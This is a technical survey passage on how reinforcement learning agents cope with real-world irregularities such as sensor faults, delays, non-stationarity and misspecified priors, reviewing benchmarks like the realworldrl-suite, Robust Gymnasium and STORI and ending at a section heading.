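# Reinforcement learning robustness to real-world irregularities that stochastic models do not capture

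## What a stochastic model of an environment assumes and leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward. Engineers use it to make robots walk and to train language models that operate software tools, and researchers have tried it in website recommendation systems. Most of its theory assumes a stochastic model, in which the environment responds to each action at random, with fixed probabilities. Real environments depart from this model in ways for which nobody has a reliable probability distribution. For example, a sensor may stick, a gearbox may wear, a service may go down for an afternoon, or a competitor may work out what the agent is doing and adapt. This report calls such departures *irregularities* and examines how far existing methods protect an agent against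 them.

### The Markov decision process

At each step the agent observes a state $s$, meaning the variables that describe the current situation, and picks an action $a$. The environment then returns a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing, written as the probability of each action in each state. The standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of the possible states and actions, the rewards, and the transition probabilities

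$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \Pr(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s,\, A_t = a).$$

What the agent tries to make large, on average, is the discounted return

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues after each step rather than stopping. The agent then plans over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

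Almost anything can be modelled this way. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) does so for a recommender system: the state is the user and their past interactions with the system, the action is the item recommended, the reward is the user's feedback, and the transition is the recommendation's effect on the user.

Often the agent cannot see the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) therefore adds an observation $o$, which the environment produces with probability $O(o \mid s)$, and the policy uses the history of observations and actions. In a typical case, *SleepWalking* (2026) studies legged robots that walk without cameras, which cannot tell what the ground is like from one set of joint readings but may be able to from a series of them. For a language model that calls software tools, *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes the user's real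 intent, the actual code behind each tool and the current health of each service in the hidden state. A POMDP models uncertainty about the current state but not about the rules, since $P$ and $O$ remain fixed and a Bayesian agent needs both to work out which hidden states are likely.

### Four assumptions and how they break

The best-known catalogue of real-world difficulties lists nine. Most of them result from four assumptions a designer makes when defining an MDP and training a policy in it.

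One assumption is that the probabilities stay fixed. Change over time in the dynamics or rewards is called non-stationarity, and in *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) built a toy robot to show its effect. A motor has to swing a rod upright while rust builds up in the joint, which they model as friction that grows roughly with the square of time. Copies of the policy that they froze every 30,000 steps got worse as the rust built up, because a policy learned at low friction had never needed the larger torques. With no rust, the later frozen copies did as well as an agent that kept learning. A recommender faces the same problem when what people want to watch shifts with the seasons, and a software agent faces it when a web service changes its interface and a call that used to work returns an error.

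Then there is the Markov property, which gives the model its name:

$$\Pr(s' \mid h, s, a) = P(s' \mid s, a) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ of earlier states and actions}.$$

The model assumes that once the agent knows the current state and action, the past gives no further information about what happens next. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear violation, though it does not describe it in these terms. A four-legged robot, walking at 1 m/s under a 5 kg load with a conventionally trained policy, shut down after 19 minutes because a joint motor overheated. The policy did not observe temperature, so a stride in minute 2 and a stride in minute 18 could produce the same observations but lead to quite different outcomes. Similarly, when a user does not click on a recommended item, the item may have bored them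 or they may never have seen it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) lists this problem under exposure bias. A software agent that receives a timeout message cannot tell from it whether the service will recover in a second or stay down all day.

An MDP allows the environment to respond to the agent's actions but assumes that it does not react to the policy. A user whose taste drifts with every video watched can in principle be modelled by including the taste in the state, but $P$ itself cannot depend on the rule by which the agent chooses. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives an example of such dependence. If a platform shows each viewer anything from their favourite category, whatever its quality, creators gain nothing from effort, and in the model's equilibrium quality collapses. The creators are responding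 to the platform's rule rather than to any single recommendation. Human drivers likewise anticipate the driving style of an autonomous car, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They might, for example, cut in front of a car that always yields. The same problem could arise for a trading program whose strategy the rest of the market has worked out.

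*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explicitly models transitions and rewards that change with the deployed policy. Its main positive result is that repeated retraining with a regularized objective converges to a stable policy when the environment responds smoothly to how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. This is a strong assumption when the environment includes an opponent.

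Finally, the designer assumes that deployment will match training. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a mismatch between training and deployment from change during operation, and a system can face both. When a robot is trained in simulation, real friction, masses and signal delays differ from the simulated ones. A recommender trained on the records of its early users later serves people whom those records barely cover.

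Zhou and colleagues tested software agents by running 21 language models on 199 clean tasks that they had disturbed in 22 ways, each tied to a documented failure. Typing errors and rewordings reduced accuracy by less than 5%, while misleading tool descriptions reduced it by about 40% and temporary faults such as timeouts by about 30%. Apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, the models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the size of these effects may not carry over to today's strongest systems, but the results show that an agent that tolerates typing errors may still fail when a tool does. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) attributes such failures to training practice, in which agents usually get carefully curated instructions and stable surroundings. Adding tool failures to training can also lower performance. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using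 Agents* (2026), agents tolerated a low rate of random failures during training, but at a rate of 10% they did clearly worse on a test without any failures.

### Known, learnable and untrusted probabilities

The harm from a broken assumption depends on what the designer knows about how it is broken. In backgammon, the dice are unpredictable but their probabilities are known, and given $P$, one can in principle compute the best policy by dynamic programming, without trial and error.

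More often the designer knows the form of the dynamics but not the parameter values. For example, a floor's friction coefficient lies in a plausible range that experience will narrow. The Bayes-adaptive MDP and the hidden-parameter MDP formalize this situation by placing a prior distribution over the unknown parameters and including the agent's current belief about them in the state. The agent can then weigh the value of learning the parameters against that of earning reward now. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) repeats an older observation that the enlarged state soon becomes too big to handle exactly.

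A problem stops being an irregularity of this kind once someone finds the right equations for it, as happened with the overheating robot. Ségas and colleagues fitted a thermal model with 22 parameters to two runs of a single robot, each over four hours long. On other runs, including some with a second robot, the model predicted motor temperatures with a typical error below 1 °C. They then trained a new policy with a penalty on the temperatures that its gait would eventually produce. The new policy, which still received no temperature reading, walked for 174 minutes and stopped only because the battery ran down.

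In the remaining case, no family of models can be trusted in that way. For example, nobody can list all the ways a rival firm might respond to a pricing program, let alone assign them probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, meaning that there is no basis for choosing the probabilities.

Putting a fault in the wrong class can make an estimate seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a robot measures a fixed distance ten times, with independent noise of variance 1 on each reading. The average of the ten has variance $10 \times 1/10^2 = 0.1$, so its typical error is about 0.32, and more readings can make that error arbitrarily small. If the sensor instead sticks at a value one unit too high, all ten readings agree, but their average is wrong by 1. Averaging ten thousand readings would give the same error.

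If the robot's software models the fault as independent noise, it still arrives at a variance of 0.1. Its 95% interval reaches 0.62 to either side of the estimate, and the true distance lies more than three standard deviations away. After a hundred readings the true distance lies ten standard deviations away. Data makes the false confidence worse. In general a sensor with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a constant offset $b$ gives an average with mean squared error

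$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + b^2,$$

and only the noise term shrinks as the number of readings $n$ grows. A stuck sensor might at least betray itself, since ten identical readings are suspicious when the noise should have variance 1. An offset underneath the ordinary noise leaves the scatter looking exactly as it should.

### Can a hidden state absorb every irregularity?

A Bayesian can handle the stuck sensor by including its offset in the model. Anything else that changes, breaks or reacts can likewise become part of a hidden state with a prior over it, which gives an ordinary POMDP with fixed probabilities. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) acknowledges that this works for every kind of non-stationarity. Gazi and colleagues go further and note that any environment is Markov if the state is the entire history. This is the best argument against treating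 irregularities as a separate problem, because on this view a stochastic model that fails to capture an irregularity is just a poor model.

A stochastic model can represent a sensor fault as a hidden state, which helps to the extent that the designer foresaw the fault and gave it roughly the right probability. Suppose each reading is the distance plus a constant offset plus noise, the offset has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and nothing is known about the distance beforehand. The variance of the distance estimate is then $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$, so an error of 1 is no longer surprising. If the designer instead gives the fault a probability of one in a hundred, the variance is $0.1 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.11$, and the model is almost as overconfident as it was without the offset. If the sensor freezes while the robot moves, its error changes with every step, and a model with a constant offset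 does not describe it.

Taking the whole history as the state does not avoid this. Gazi and colleagues admit that such a state may be too large to use. A more fundamental problem is that the agent gets only one sample of each transition, because, as Behdin and colleagues note, it can never return to an earlier history. Everything it infers about the future therefore depends on extra assumptions about which histories are similar. Workable versions of the idea state such assumptions explicitly. The hidden-mode MDP, for instance, represents a changing environment as switching infrequently among a few modes. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) points out that this model fits poorly when other agents are learning, since their policies may change constantly and the number of modes would be enormous.

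Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. For a Bayesian agent, this means that its prior gives the true environment a probability above zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes what may go wrong without this assumption. Beliefs can oscillate forever, stated probabilities need not match frequencies, and estimates of averages and of hidden variables can be badly off. Even without realizability, if a model has prior weight $w$, the agent's total prediction loss, measured in logarithms of probability, exceeds that model's loss by at most $\log(1/w)$. This bound limits only how much worse the agent's forecasts can be than those of the models it considers, and does not guarantee good actions.

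Realizability, the assumption that an agent's prior includes the true environment, may be inconsistent when there are several agents, because each agent's prior must include other agents that are reasoning about it. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) constructed a class of policies rich enough to avoid this circularity. They also found that a Bayes-optimal agent in an unknown environment may fail to act optimally even as its experience grows without limit. Realizability is therefore necessary for the usual guarantees but not sufficient for good behaviour.

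Nor does a sliver of probability on the truth help much in the short run. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bounded the damage for Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one model at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Over $H$ steps, a wrong prior costs at most

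$$2H^2 \varepsilon B,$$

where $B$ is the largest gap between the average rewards of any two actions and $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the wrong prior and the right one, the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any event. The bound holds almost unchanged for POMDPs with a prior, and in the worst case nothing better than a constant factor is possible. Read one way, this is reassuring: small errors in the prior do small harm. But an agent cannot lose more than $HB$ in any event, so the bound has content only while $H < 1/(2\varepsilon)$. With a prior that is off by 0.01, that is 50 steps. If the prior excludes what actually happens, $\varepsilon$ equals 1 and the bound is empty from the start.

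Aryal and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. One pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, but in a "risky" world the better one also carries some chance of a loss of 1000. The world was risky 99% of the time. A Bayesian agent whose prior matched that figure had a median regret of 9.6, where regret is the shortfall against the best policy for someone who knew the true world. An otherwise identical agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a median regret of 609.6. Both priors gave the true world some probability, and a single loss of 1000 would have been enough for either agent to identify a risky world, but only after incurring the loss. Aryal and colleagues deliberately made the error in the second prior extreme, so the size of the gap proves little about typical cases. However, designers have the least data for setting a prior when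 faults are rare and severe.

### Average-case, risk-averse and worst-case objectives

If the probabilities deserve only limited trust, the designer can also change what the agent maximizes. Write $\hat P$ for the nominal model, the single best estimate of the environment. The ordinary, average-case objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P,\pi}[G].$$

A risk-averse objective looks at the bad runs instead. A common choice, the conditional value at risk, is the mean return over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs, where $q_\alpha$ is the return that marks the edge of that share:

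$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P,\pi}[\,G \mid G \le q_\alpha\,].$$

A worst-case objective gives up the single model. It takes an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of models and maximizes the return under the least favourable one:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[G].$$

Robust MDPs apply this to sets of transition probabilities. Credal sets, which are closed convex sets of distributions, apply it to beliefs in general.

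The three objectives can select different policies. Suppose a robot's fast gait earns a return of 10, or −20 if it falls, and its slow gait always earns 7. Under the nominal model, the chance of a fall with the fast gait is 5%. The fast gait's average return is $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 20 = 8.5$, so the average-case objective selects it. The worst 5% of its runs are the falls, with a mean return of −20, so the risk-averse objective at $\alpha = 0.05$ selects the slow gait.

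That caution still depends on the 5%. The risk-averse value is the lowest mean obtainable by multiplying the nominal probability of each run by at most $1/\alpha$, here 20, while keeping the total at 1. An event with zero probability in the nominal model therefore stays at zero, however risk-averse the designer is. The worst-case objective can account for such an event only if $\mathcal{U}$ includes a model in which it can happen, and the result depends on how wide $\mathcal{U}$ is. If the chance of a fall can be anything up to 20%, the fast gait guarantees a mean of only 4, which is worse than the slow gait. If the limit is 8%, the fast gait guarantees 7.6, which is better. The ranking changes at 10%, and the formula doesn't determine whether the limit should be above or below that.

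## Irregularities listed in catalogues of real-world challenges, and their measured effect

Whether an uncertainty set should allow a robot to fall in 8% of runs or in 20% depends on what goes wrong in practice and how much harm it does. To find out, researchers have listed the difficulties they met in real systems. They have also built simulators that produce such difficulties on demand, to measure how far an agent's return drops.

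### The nine challenges

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) give the best-known list in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. They based it on their own and their collaborators' experience with physical machines and large software services, so it does not measure how often each difficulty occurs.

| Challenge | Example | Irregular environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Training from fixed logs | Records left by the previous controller | No |
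| Learning from limited samples | A system that allows one decision an hour | No |
| Large state and action spaces | The sensors and controls of a data centre's cooling | No |
| Safety constraints | Limits on temperature, contact force or battery level | In part |
| Partial observability and non-stationarity | Unseen wear on a motor | Yes |
| Unclear or multiple objectives | Speed against energy use | No |
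| Explanations for operators | Finding the cause of an error afterwards | No |
| Real-time inference | A recommender that must answer within milliseconds | In part |
| Delays | Slow brakes on a robot vehicle | Yes |

Five of the nine challenges would exist even in a perfectly regular environment. An agent that can make only a thousand decisions has trouble learning even if the transition probabilities never change, and an operator wants to know why a pump shut down whether or not the pump is worn. These are separate engineering problems, but they can make irregularities harder to handle. For example, logs from a controller that worked well contain few breakdowns for a new agent to learn from.

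Partial observability and non-stationarity share one entry because similar hidden causes can look like either. A pump that slowly loses efficiency looks like change over time. Small differences between robots of the same model look like randomness, since the agent cannot tell which robot it is controlling. An engineer who sees only these effects therefore cannot tell whether the cause is a drifting parameter, a missing variable or ordinary noise.

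Delays violate the MDP assumption that the agent acts on the current state and its action takes effect at once. If the observation arrives $n$ steps late, the agent is reacting to the state from $n$ steps earlier. Some delays are very long. In a recommender system, feedback on whether a user valued an item may take weeks to arrive. Real-time inference is partly a delay problem too, because an MDP's state doesn't change while the agent chooses an action, whereas a robot that is losing its balance keeps falling while its computer calculates what to do.

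Safety constraints are usually part of the task description, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that operators often take a limit for granted without writing it down, and that logs will contain very few violations. An agent can then run into a limit that appears in neither its data nor its specification.

The 2019 list also proposes ways to score an agent. One is the mean return over $K$ disturbed test environments with transition probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_K$:

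$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{P_k,\pi}[G].$$

A mean score can hide complete failure in one environment. If one policy scores 900 in nine test environments and 0 in the tenth, and another scores 800 in all ten, the first has the higher mean, 810 against 800. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore also propose a worst-case score, the value that a robust MDP maximizes, which ranks the second policy higher. They say they want an agent that does well under every disturbance, but most published tests, including their own later ones, report means.

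### Turning the list into tests

A year later, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, turned eight of the nine challenges into tests. They left out the ninth, explanations, because these are hard to score objectively. Their software, the realworldrl-suite, adds adjustable faults to simulated control tasks. They used four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. The cart task has five observed quantities and one control, while the humanoid task has 67 observed quantities and 21 controls.

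They trained two algorithms that were among the strongest on such tasks at the time. Both learn one neural network that predicts the return of an action and another that chooses actions. D4PG (Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradient) adjusts a deterministic policy to raise the predicted return. DMPO (Distributional Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization) samples several actions, gives more weight to those with higher predicted returns, and trains a stochastic policy to imitate them. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, with five random seeds per setting. The usual score was the mean return over the last 100 episodes.

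The delay experiments used a buffer between agent and environment to hold back actions, observations or rewards for a fixed number of steps. Delaying actions or observations lowered the return quickly. Delaying rewards did much less harm, and except on the humanoid, the return did not fall significantly until the delay reached about 100 steps. This is probably because an agent can still connect a late reward with the action that earned it, but cannot undo an action it chose using old information.

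A constant delay is the mildest kind because adding the agent's last $n$ actions to the delayed observation restores the Markov property. Earlier work on a robot vehicle with slow brakes used recent history in this way. In these experiments, D4PG and DMPO used feed-forward networks without memory, so part of the measured performance loss comes from the choice of network. The buffer also has a fixed length during each run, although the challenge it represents involves unknown delays.

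The sensor tests have two versions. A stuck sensor repeats its last value for $k$ steps, and a dropped sensor returns zero for $k$ steps. In both, each reading fails independently with probability $p$ at each step. A reading that works for $1/p$ steps on average and then fails for $k$ steps is wrong for a share

$$\frac{k}{k + 1/p}$$

of the time, which ranges from 1% for $p = 0.01$ and $k = 1$ to 50% for $p = 0.1$ and $k = 10$. Both faults cut the final return considerably. In small doses, stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones. Neither gives the agent any fresh information, but a value from a moment ago is usually close to the truth and a zero may not be.

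To represent wear and variation between machines, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues changed the simulated bodies. They first trained D4PG without faults, then altered one property at a time, such as the length of the pole or the friction under the feet. In many cases the policy failed completely. In a second set of experiments, the property changed every episode during training. One schedule drew its value uniformly from a range, while the other raised it by random amounts up to a limit and then reset it, as when a worn part is replaced. Wider ranges slowed learning under both schedules.

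Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulated a slow computer both with the action delay already described and by making the agent hold each action for several steps. Performance fell further as the number of steps grew. It fell less for the quadruped than for the cart or the two-legged walker, even though the quadruped has far more joints and sensors. They attribute this to its stability, since a body on four legs stays upright for a while without correction.

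The constraint tests counted how often an agent broke limits, such as those on the cart's range of travel or acceleration. The violations clustered at certain phases of the swing. Rewarding the agent for respecting the limits reduced the violations, but when this reward had too much weight, the agent neglected the task.

Adding up to 100 readings of random noise to the observations did almost no damage. The final return was unchanged on three of the four tasks, and learning slowed slightly in some cases. The agents learned to ignore the noise, which was independent and had a fixed distribution, the kind that stochastic models describe best.

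### The combined test

Real machines seldom have one fault at a time, so Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also switched on most of the faults together, at three levels.

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Observation delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Reward delay (steps) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Steps for which each action is held | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Noise on actions and on observations (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
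| Stuck sensors: probability and length | 0.01, 1 step | 0.05, 5 steps | 0.1, 10 steps |
| Dropped sensors: probability and length | 0.01, 1 step | 0.05, 5 steps | 0.1, 10 steps |
| Added readings of pure noise | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Pole length on the cart (normally 1) | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |

The walking tasks have their own ranges for a changed body part or joint. The highest possible score is about 1000.

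| Algorithm and level | Cart and pole | Two-legged walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, no faults | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| D4PG, easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| D4PG, medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1.3 |
| D4PG, hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1.3 |
| DMPO, no faults | 859 | 978 | 998 | 788 |
| DMPO, easy | 464 | 474 | 568 | 1.3 |
| DMPO, medium | 156 | 65 | 180 | 1.3 |
| DMPO, hard | 138 | 63 | 145 | 1.4 |

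These results are a baseline from 2020 algorithms that nobody had adapted to the faults, so they are weak evidence of how well a method designed for the faults could do. The losses are still striking, because each easy fault on its own had left the agents close to their best performance. D4PG kept 79% of its score on the quadruped, a little over half on the cart and the two-legged walker, and 11% on the humanoid.

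Some of this loss comes from the faults adding up. The easy level has nine active faults, and if each independently reduced the return by 5%, $0.95^9$, or 63%, would remain, which is not far from the results on the cart and the two-legged walker. The delays also add up. An agent that sees the world three steps late, and whose actions take effect three steps later, is six steps behind, the same lag that a single delay causes at the medium level.

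The humanoid's collapse needs a further explanation, and its instability fits the results better than the number of stuck sensors. A humanoid that reacts late falls over and earns almost nothing afterwards. The humanoid does have many sensor faults: with 67 readings that each stick 1% of the time, at least one is stuck in about half of all steps ($1 - 0.99^{67} \approx 0.49$), compared with 5% for the cart. But the quadruped has 78 readings, and therefore more faults, and it lost the least.

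Even the easy setting raises the humanoid's joint damping, which resists movement, to between 0.6 and 0.8, at least six times the listed default of 0.1. The other three bodies stay near their normal proportions at this level, so the drop from 934 to 103 may overstate how much more fragile the humanoid is.

The faults also make logged data less useful for training agents. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recorded partly trained DMPO policies at the easy level and trained other agents on the recordings. These agents performed poorly on the cart and the two-legged walker, though one method learned a mediocre gait for the quadruped. The humanoid yielded no useful recordings because the policy meant to generate them could not walk.

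### What faults with known distributions can measure

The experimenter sets the rules for all the suite's faults in advance. Sensors fail independently, with a fixed probability and for a fixed number of steps. The body changes only between episodes. The test is therefore an ordinary POMDP, which an agent can in principle learn from experience.

The agents in the combined test trained with the faults on throughout. At the hard level, an agent with memory could learn that a sensor reading zero recovers after ten steps. On a real machine, a broken sensor may never recover, or a loose cable may disable five sensors at once. The scores therefore measure only how much the listed faults harm agents that have trained with them. An unlisted fault could do more or less damage.

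The changed bodies introduced only after D4PG was trained are closer to an unexpected irregularity, and the policy often failed outright on them. But the experimenters still chose which properties to change and how far. A repeatable test can hardly avoid this, because someone has to specify how the faults arise. It can, however, keep some faults out of training or let an opponent choose them.

### Disturbances at three points, chosen by chance or by an opponent

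The later catalogues agree with the 2019 list that environments change over time, and most of them also list hidden variables. They differ mainly in what produces the change. The broadest set of tests comes from Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, with more than sixty tasks from robotics, safety-constrained control and problems with several agents. They sort disturbances by the point at which these enter the loop between agent and environment. A disturbance can alter what the agent observes, either the state or the reward, or it can alter the action on its way to the environment:

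$$\tilde s_t = D_s(s_t), \qquad \tilde r_t = D_r(r_t), \qquad \tilde a_t = D_a(a_t).$$

An irregularity can also alter the environment by replacing the nominal transition probabilities and rewards $(P^0, r^0)$ with others $(P, r)$. The choice of remedy depends on what the irregularity changes. A false reading doesn't change the environment, so a better estimate of the state can correct for it, but a better estimate can't undo a movement that a robot arm has already made in the wrong direction.

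Gu and colleagues distinguish four modes of disturbance. Random disturbance adds noise from a known distribution. An internal shift changes the robot, for instance the length of its torso, and an external disturbance changes its surroundings, for instance the wind. In the adversarial mode, an opponent picks the most harmful disturbance. This mode doesn't need a probability distribution, whereas the realworldrl-suite always does. It still needs a limit, such as a region around the true state that must contain the false state, so the designer has to know how severe a disturbance can get, but not how likely it is.

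A disturbance can be present during both training and testing, or only during testing. Gu and colleagues compared the two cases using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, on a simulated two-legged runner. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to its observations or actions. The return fell as the noise grew, and it fell most when the noise was present only during testing. This is evidence that scores from agents trained with a fault, like those in the 2020 combined test, can understate the harm that the same fault does to agents trained without it.

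Methods designed for robustness had trouble too. OMPO, a method for shifting dynamics, did much worse when gravity and wind varied, or when a hopping robot's torso and foot changed length, than in a stable environment. RSC, a method aimed at misleading correlations, held up better than two other robust methods in a door-opening task where the door's distance and handle height varied together, and in a lifting task where an object's position varied with its colour. However, it was slow to train. Robustness in these tests depended on whether the method matched the disturbance. Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers designing each method for one kind of disturbance and testing it in a purpose-built environment.

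Disturbance in training sometimes helped. One algorithm for safety-constrained walking, PCRPO, did better with noise on its actions or on its cost signal than without, while a similar algorithm, CRPO, quickly got worse. Tool-using language agents coped with rare failures in training but did worse with frequent ones. Whether disturbance helps seems to depend on the algorithm and the amount, and these experiments do not offer a rule for finding a useful amount in advance.

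For the adversarial mode, Gu and colleagues used a language model as the opponent. Given the task, current state and reward, it generated the false state that a PPO agent controlling a four-legged robot would see. These false states hurt the agent's performance more than uniform random noise confined to the same range, and more frequent attacks did more harm. Random noise is therefore a poor guide to the harm a deliberate disturbance of the same size can do. A better opponent might do even more damage, so these results don't establish the worst case.

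### Learned models that overlook rare events

*STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) sorts disturbances by how they affect an agent that learns a world model, an internal simulation of its environment. It builds five types into Atari video games: corrupted actions, random events that do not depend on the action, drift in the rules, observations that the agent must learn to interpret, and observations with missing information. The ordinary game screen shows nearly everything, but only as pixels, so it is an example of the fourth type and serves as the baseline.

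The agents DreamerV3 and STORM each trained for 100,000 steps on every version of four games, with three random seeds. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, DreamerV3 scored 60.7 on the normal game. It scored 8.7 when a random action replaced its own with probability 0.3, 13.8 when a hit on a block failed to count with probability 0.25, and 1.9 when only a moving circle of the screen was visible. STORM scored 24.2 on the normal game and 9.2, 16.4 and 4.0 with the same three changes. DreamerV3's three runs on the normal game differed widely (standard deviation 41.9), which makes comparisons with its average there unreliable, but both agents' average scores were lower on every disturbed version of Breakout.

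In Boxing a wrong move does less harm, since a player can retreat and try again, and hiding the clock and the score made no real difference. Like the quadruped's results, this suggests that the damage from a fault depends heavily on how much opportunity the task gives the agent to recover.

Barsainyan and colleagues also tested the world models' predictions directly in BankHeist, a game of robbing banks by car. They added a rare random event that moves the player to another city, repeated a single action for 1000 steps, and compared the variance of the game's states with the variance each agent's world model predicted. The random event raised the true variance by about 300, while the predicted variance rose by about 0.005 for DreamerV3 and 0.012 for STORM. The paper's conclusion describes this as an underestimate by a factor of 300, but the figure is a difference between variances, not a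 ratio.

This result covers only one action in one game. But the event had a fixed probability and was present throughout training, so in stochastic modelling it counts as a regular part of the environment, and the models almost entirely failed to capture it. They were overconfident, as in the stuck-sensor example, but here the wrong model came from the learning algorithm rather than the designer. In the version of BankHeist whose rules switched back and forth, the models' prediction error was five to seven times as large after a switch as before it.

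High scores did not prove that an agent was robust either, so a benchmark that reports only returns can be misleading. In BankHeist, DreamerV3 averaged 850 with parts of the city hidden, compared with 562 in the normal game. It did this by staying near the city gates and robbing the nearest banks, where the missing information hardly mattered. In Gopher, where a farmer defends carrots against a burrowing animal, DreamerV3 more than tripled its average score because Barsainyan and colleagues had programmed the disturbance in a way that accidentally created an easy source of points.

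Barsainyan and colleagues also borrow an older classification of uncertainty that includes cases where the probabilities themselves are unreliable, such as nuclear accidents. This is close to Knightian uncertainty. None of their five types represents it, because a programmer who adds an event to a game has to give it a probability or a schedule.

### Changing users and adaptive attackers

The physical simulators and the games keep the same set of states and actions for as long as the agent runs, but systems that deal with people may not. In their January 2026 survey, Gazi and colleagues name two main difficulties: the agent gets few chances to interact, and the environment changes so much between deployments that someone has to redesign the algorithm.

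Their contrasting case is an agent that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its opponents drove differently from race to race, but the cars, controls and scoring stayed the same, and a policy trained entirely in simulation needed no further learning. A phone application that decides when to send health advice lacks this stability. Its inputs might be the user's heart rate and reported stress. Within a few years, new devices and habits can change how these relate to each other and which quantities the application can record. At that point the old transition probabilities are wrong, and some of the states they refer to no longer exist.

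The two difficulties make each other worse. An agent could keep up with a changing user by experimenting more, but a user who gets too many unhelpful messages may delete the application, which ends data collection from that user. Gazi and colleagues therefore describe deployment as a cycle in which people study the data between runs and revise the algorithm, rather than relying on a single policy throughout. In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had mentioned changing sets of states and actions only as a possible addition to their nine challenges.

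In computer security, the agent's opponent has a reason to find its weaknesses. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, February 2026), named for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review common in the field, covers 66 influential papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to tasks such as detecting intrusions and defending networks. Unlike the other catalogues, it counts how often researchers leave a known difficulty untreated. In 40 of the papers (61%), the task hid relevant information from the agent and the researchers did not fully deal with this. In eight of those 40, they acknowledged the problem but did not address it. In 36 papers (55%), researchers did not fully deal with change over time. They most often omitted changes in the behaviour of other parties, as when a network defender trains against an attacker who never changes tactics. Two reviewers judged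 each paper and initially agreed on 81.5% of the ratings, so the exact percentages depend partly on judgement.

McFadden and colleagues also measured the effect of such omissions. In one experiment, an agent searched websites for a weakness that lets an attacker insert malicious code. The original design recorded several different pieces of code as the same state, which needlessly hid part of the task from the agent. With separate states, the agent found 85% of the weaknesses instead of 75%, although the confidence intervals overlap.

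The larger effects came from a simulated company network with 13 computers, where the defender's best possible score is zero. In this simulator, the defender normally moves first in each round. A defender trained this way scored −17.2, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Only the order of moves had changed, and a real attacker has no reason to follow the simulator's order. A defender trained with the attacker moving first lost much less when the order was reversed, going from −15.8 to −21.0.

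Changing the attacker did even more harm. One scripted attacker heads straight for the most important server, and a second takes over the rest of the network on the way. A defender trained against the first scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against the second. Both scripts are fixed, so these scores measure the effect of an unfamiliar opponent, not of one who studies the defender and adapts, which could do more damage.

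McFadden and colleagues recommend training against both attackers as a remedy. In their experiment, this evened out the losses, and the resulting defender scored −40.2 against the direct attacker and −79.2 against the wandering one. Against a mixture of the two, it scored −60.2, while the defender trained only against the direct attacker scored −61.4, a difference well inside the margin of error. Compared with training only against the direct attacker, training against both improved the worst case but left the average about the same.

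## Randomized training and learning after deployment

Training a network defender against two attackers instead of one evened out its losses. The most common remedy for irregularities applies this idea on a larger scale. Engineers randomly vary a simulator, train one policy on all the variants and deploy that policy unchanged. The other common remedy is to let the agent keep learning after deployment. Randomized training requires someone to choose a probability distribution, and learning after deployment only helps if the agent gets useful data before serious harm occurs.

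### Training on many simulated worlds

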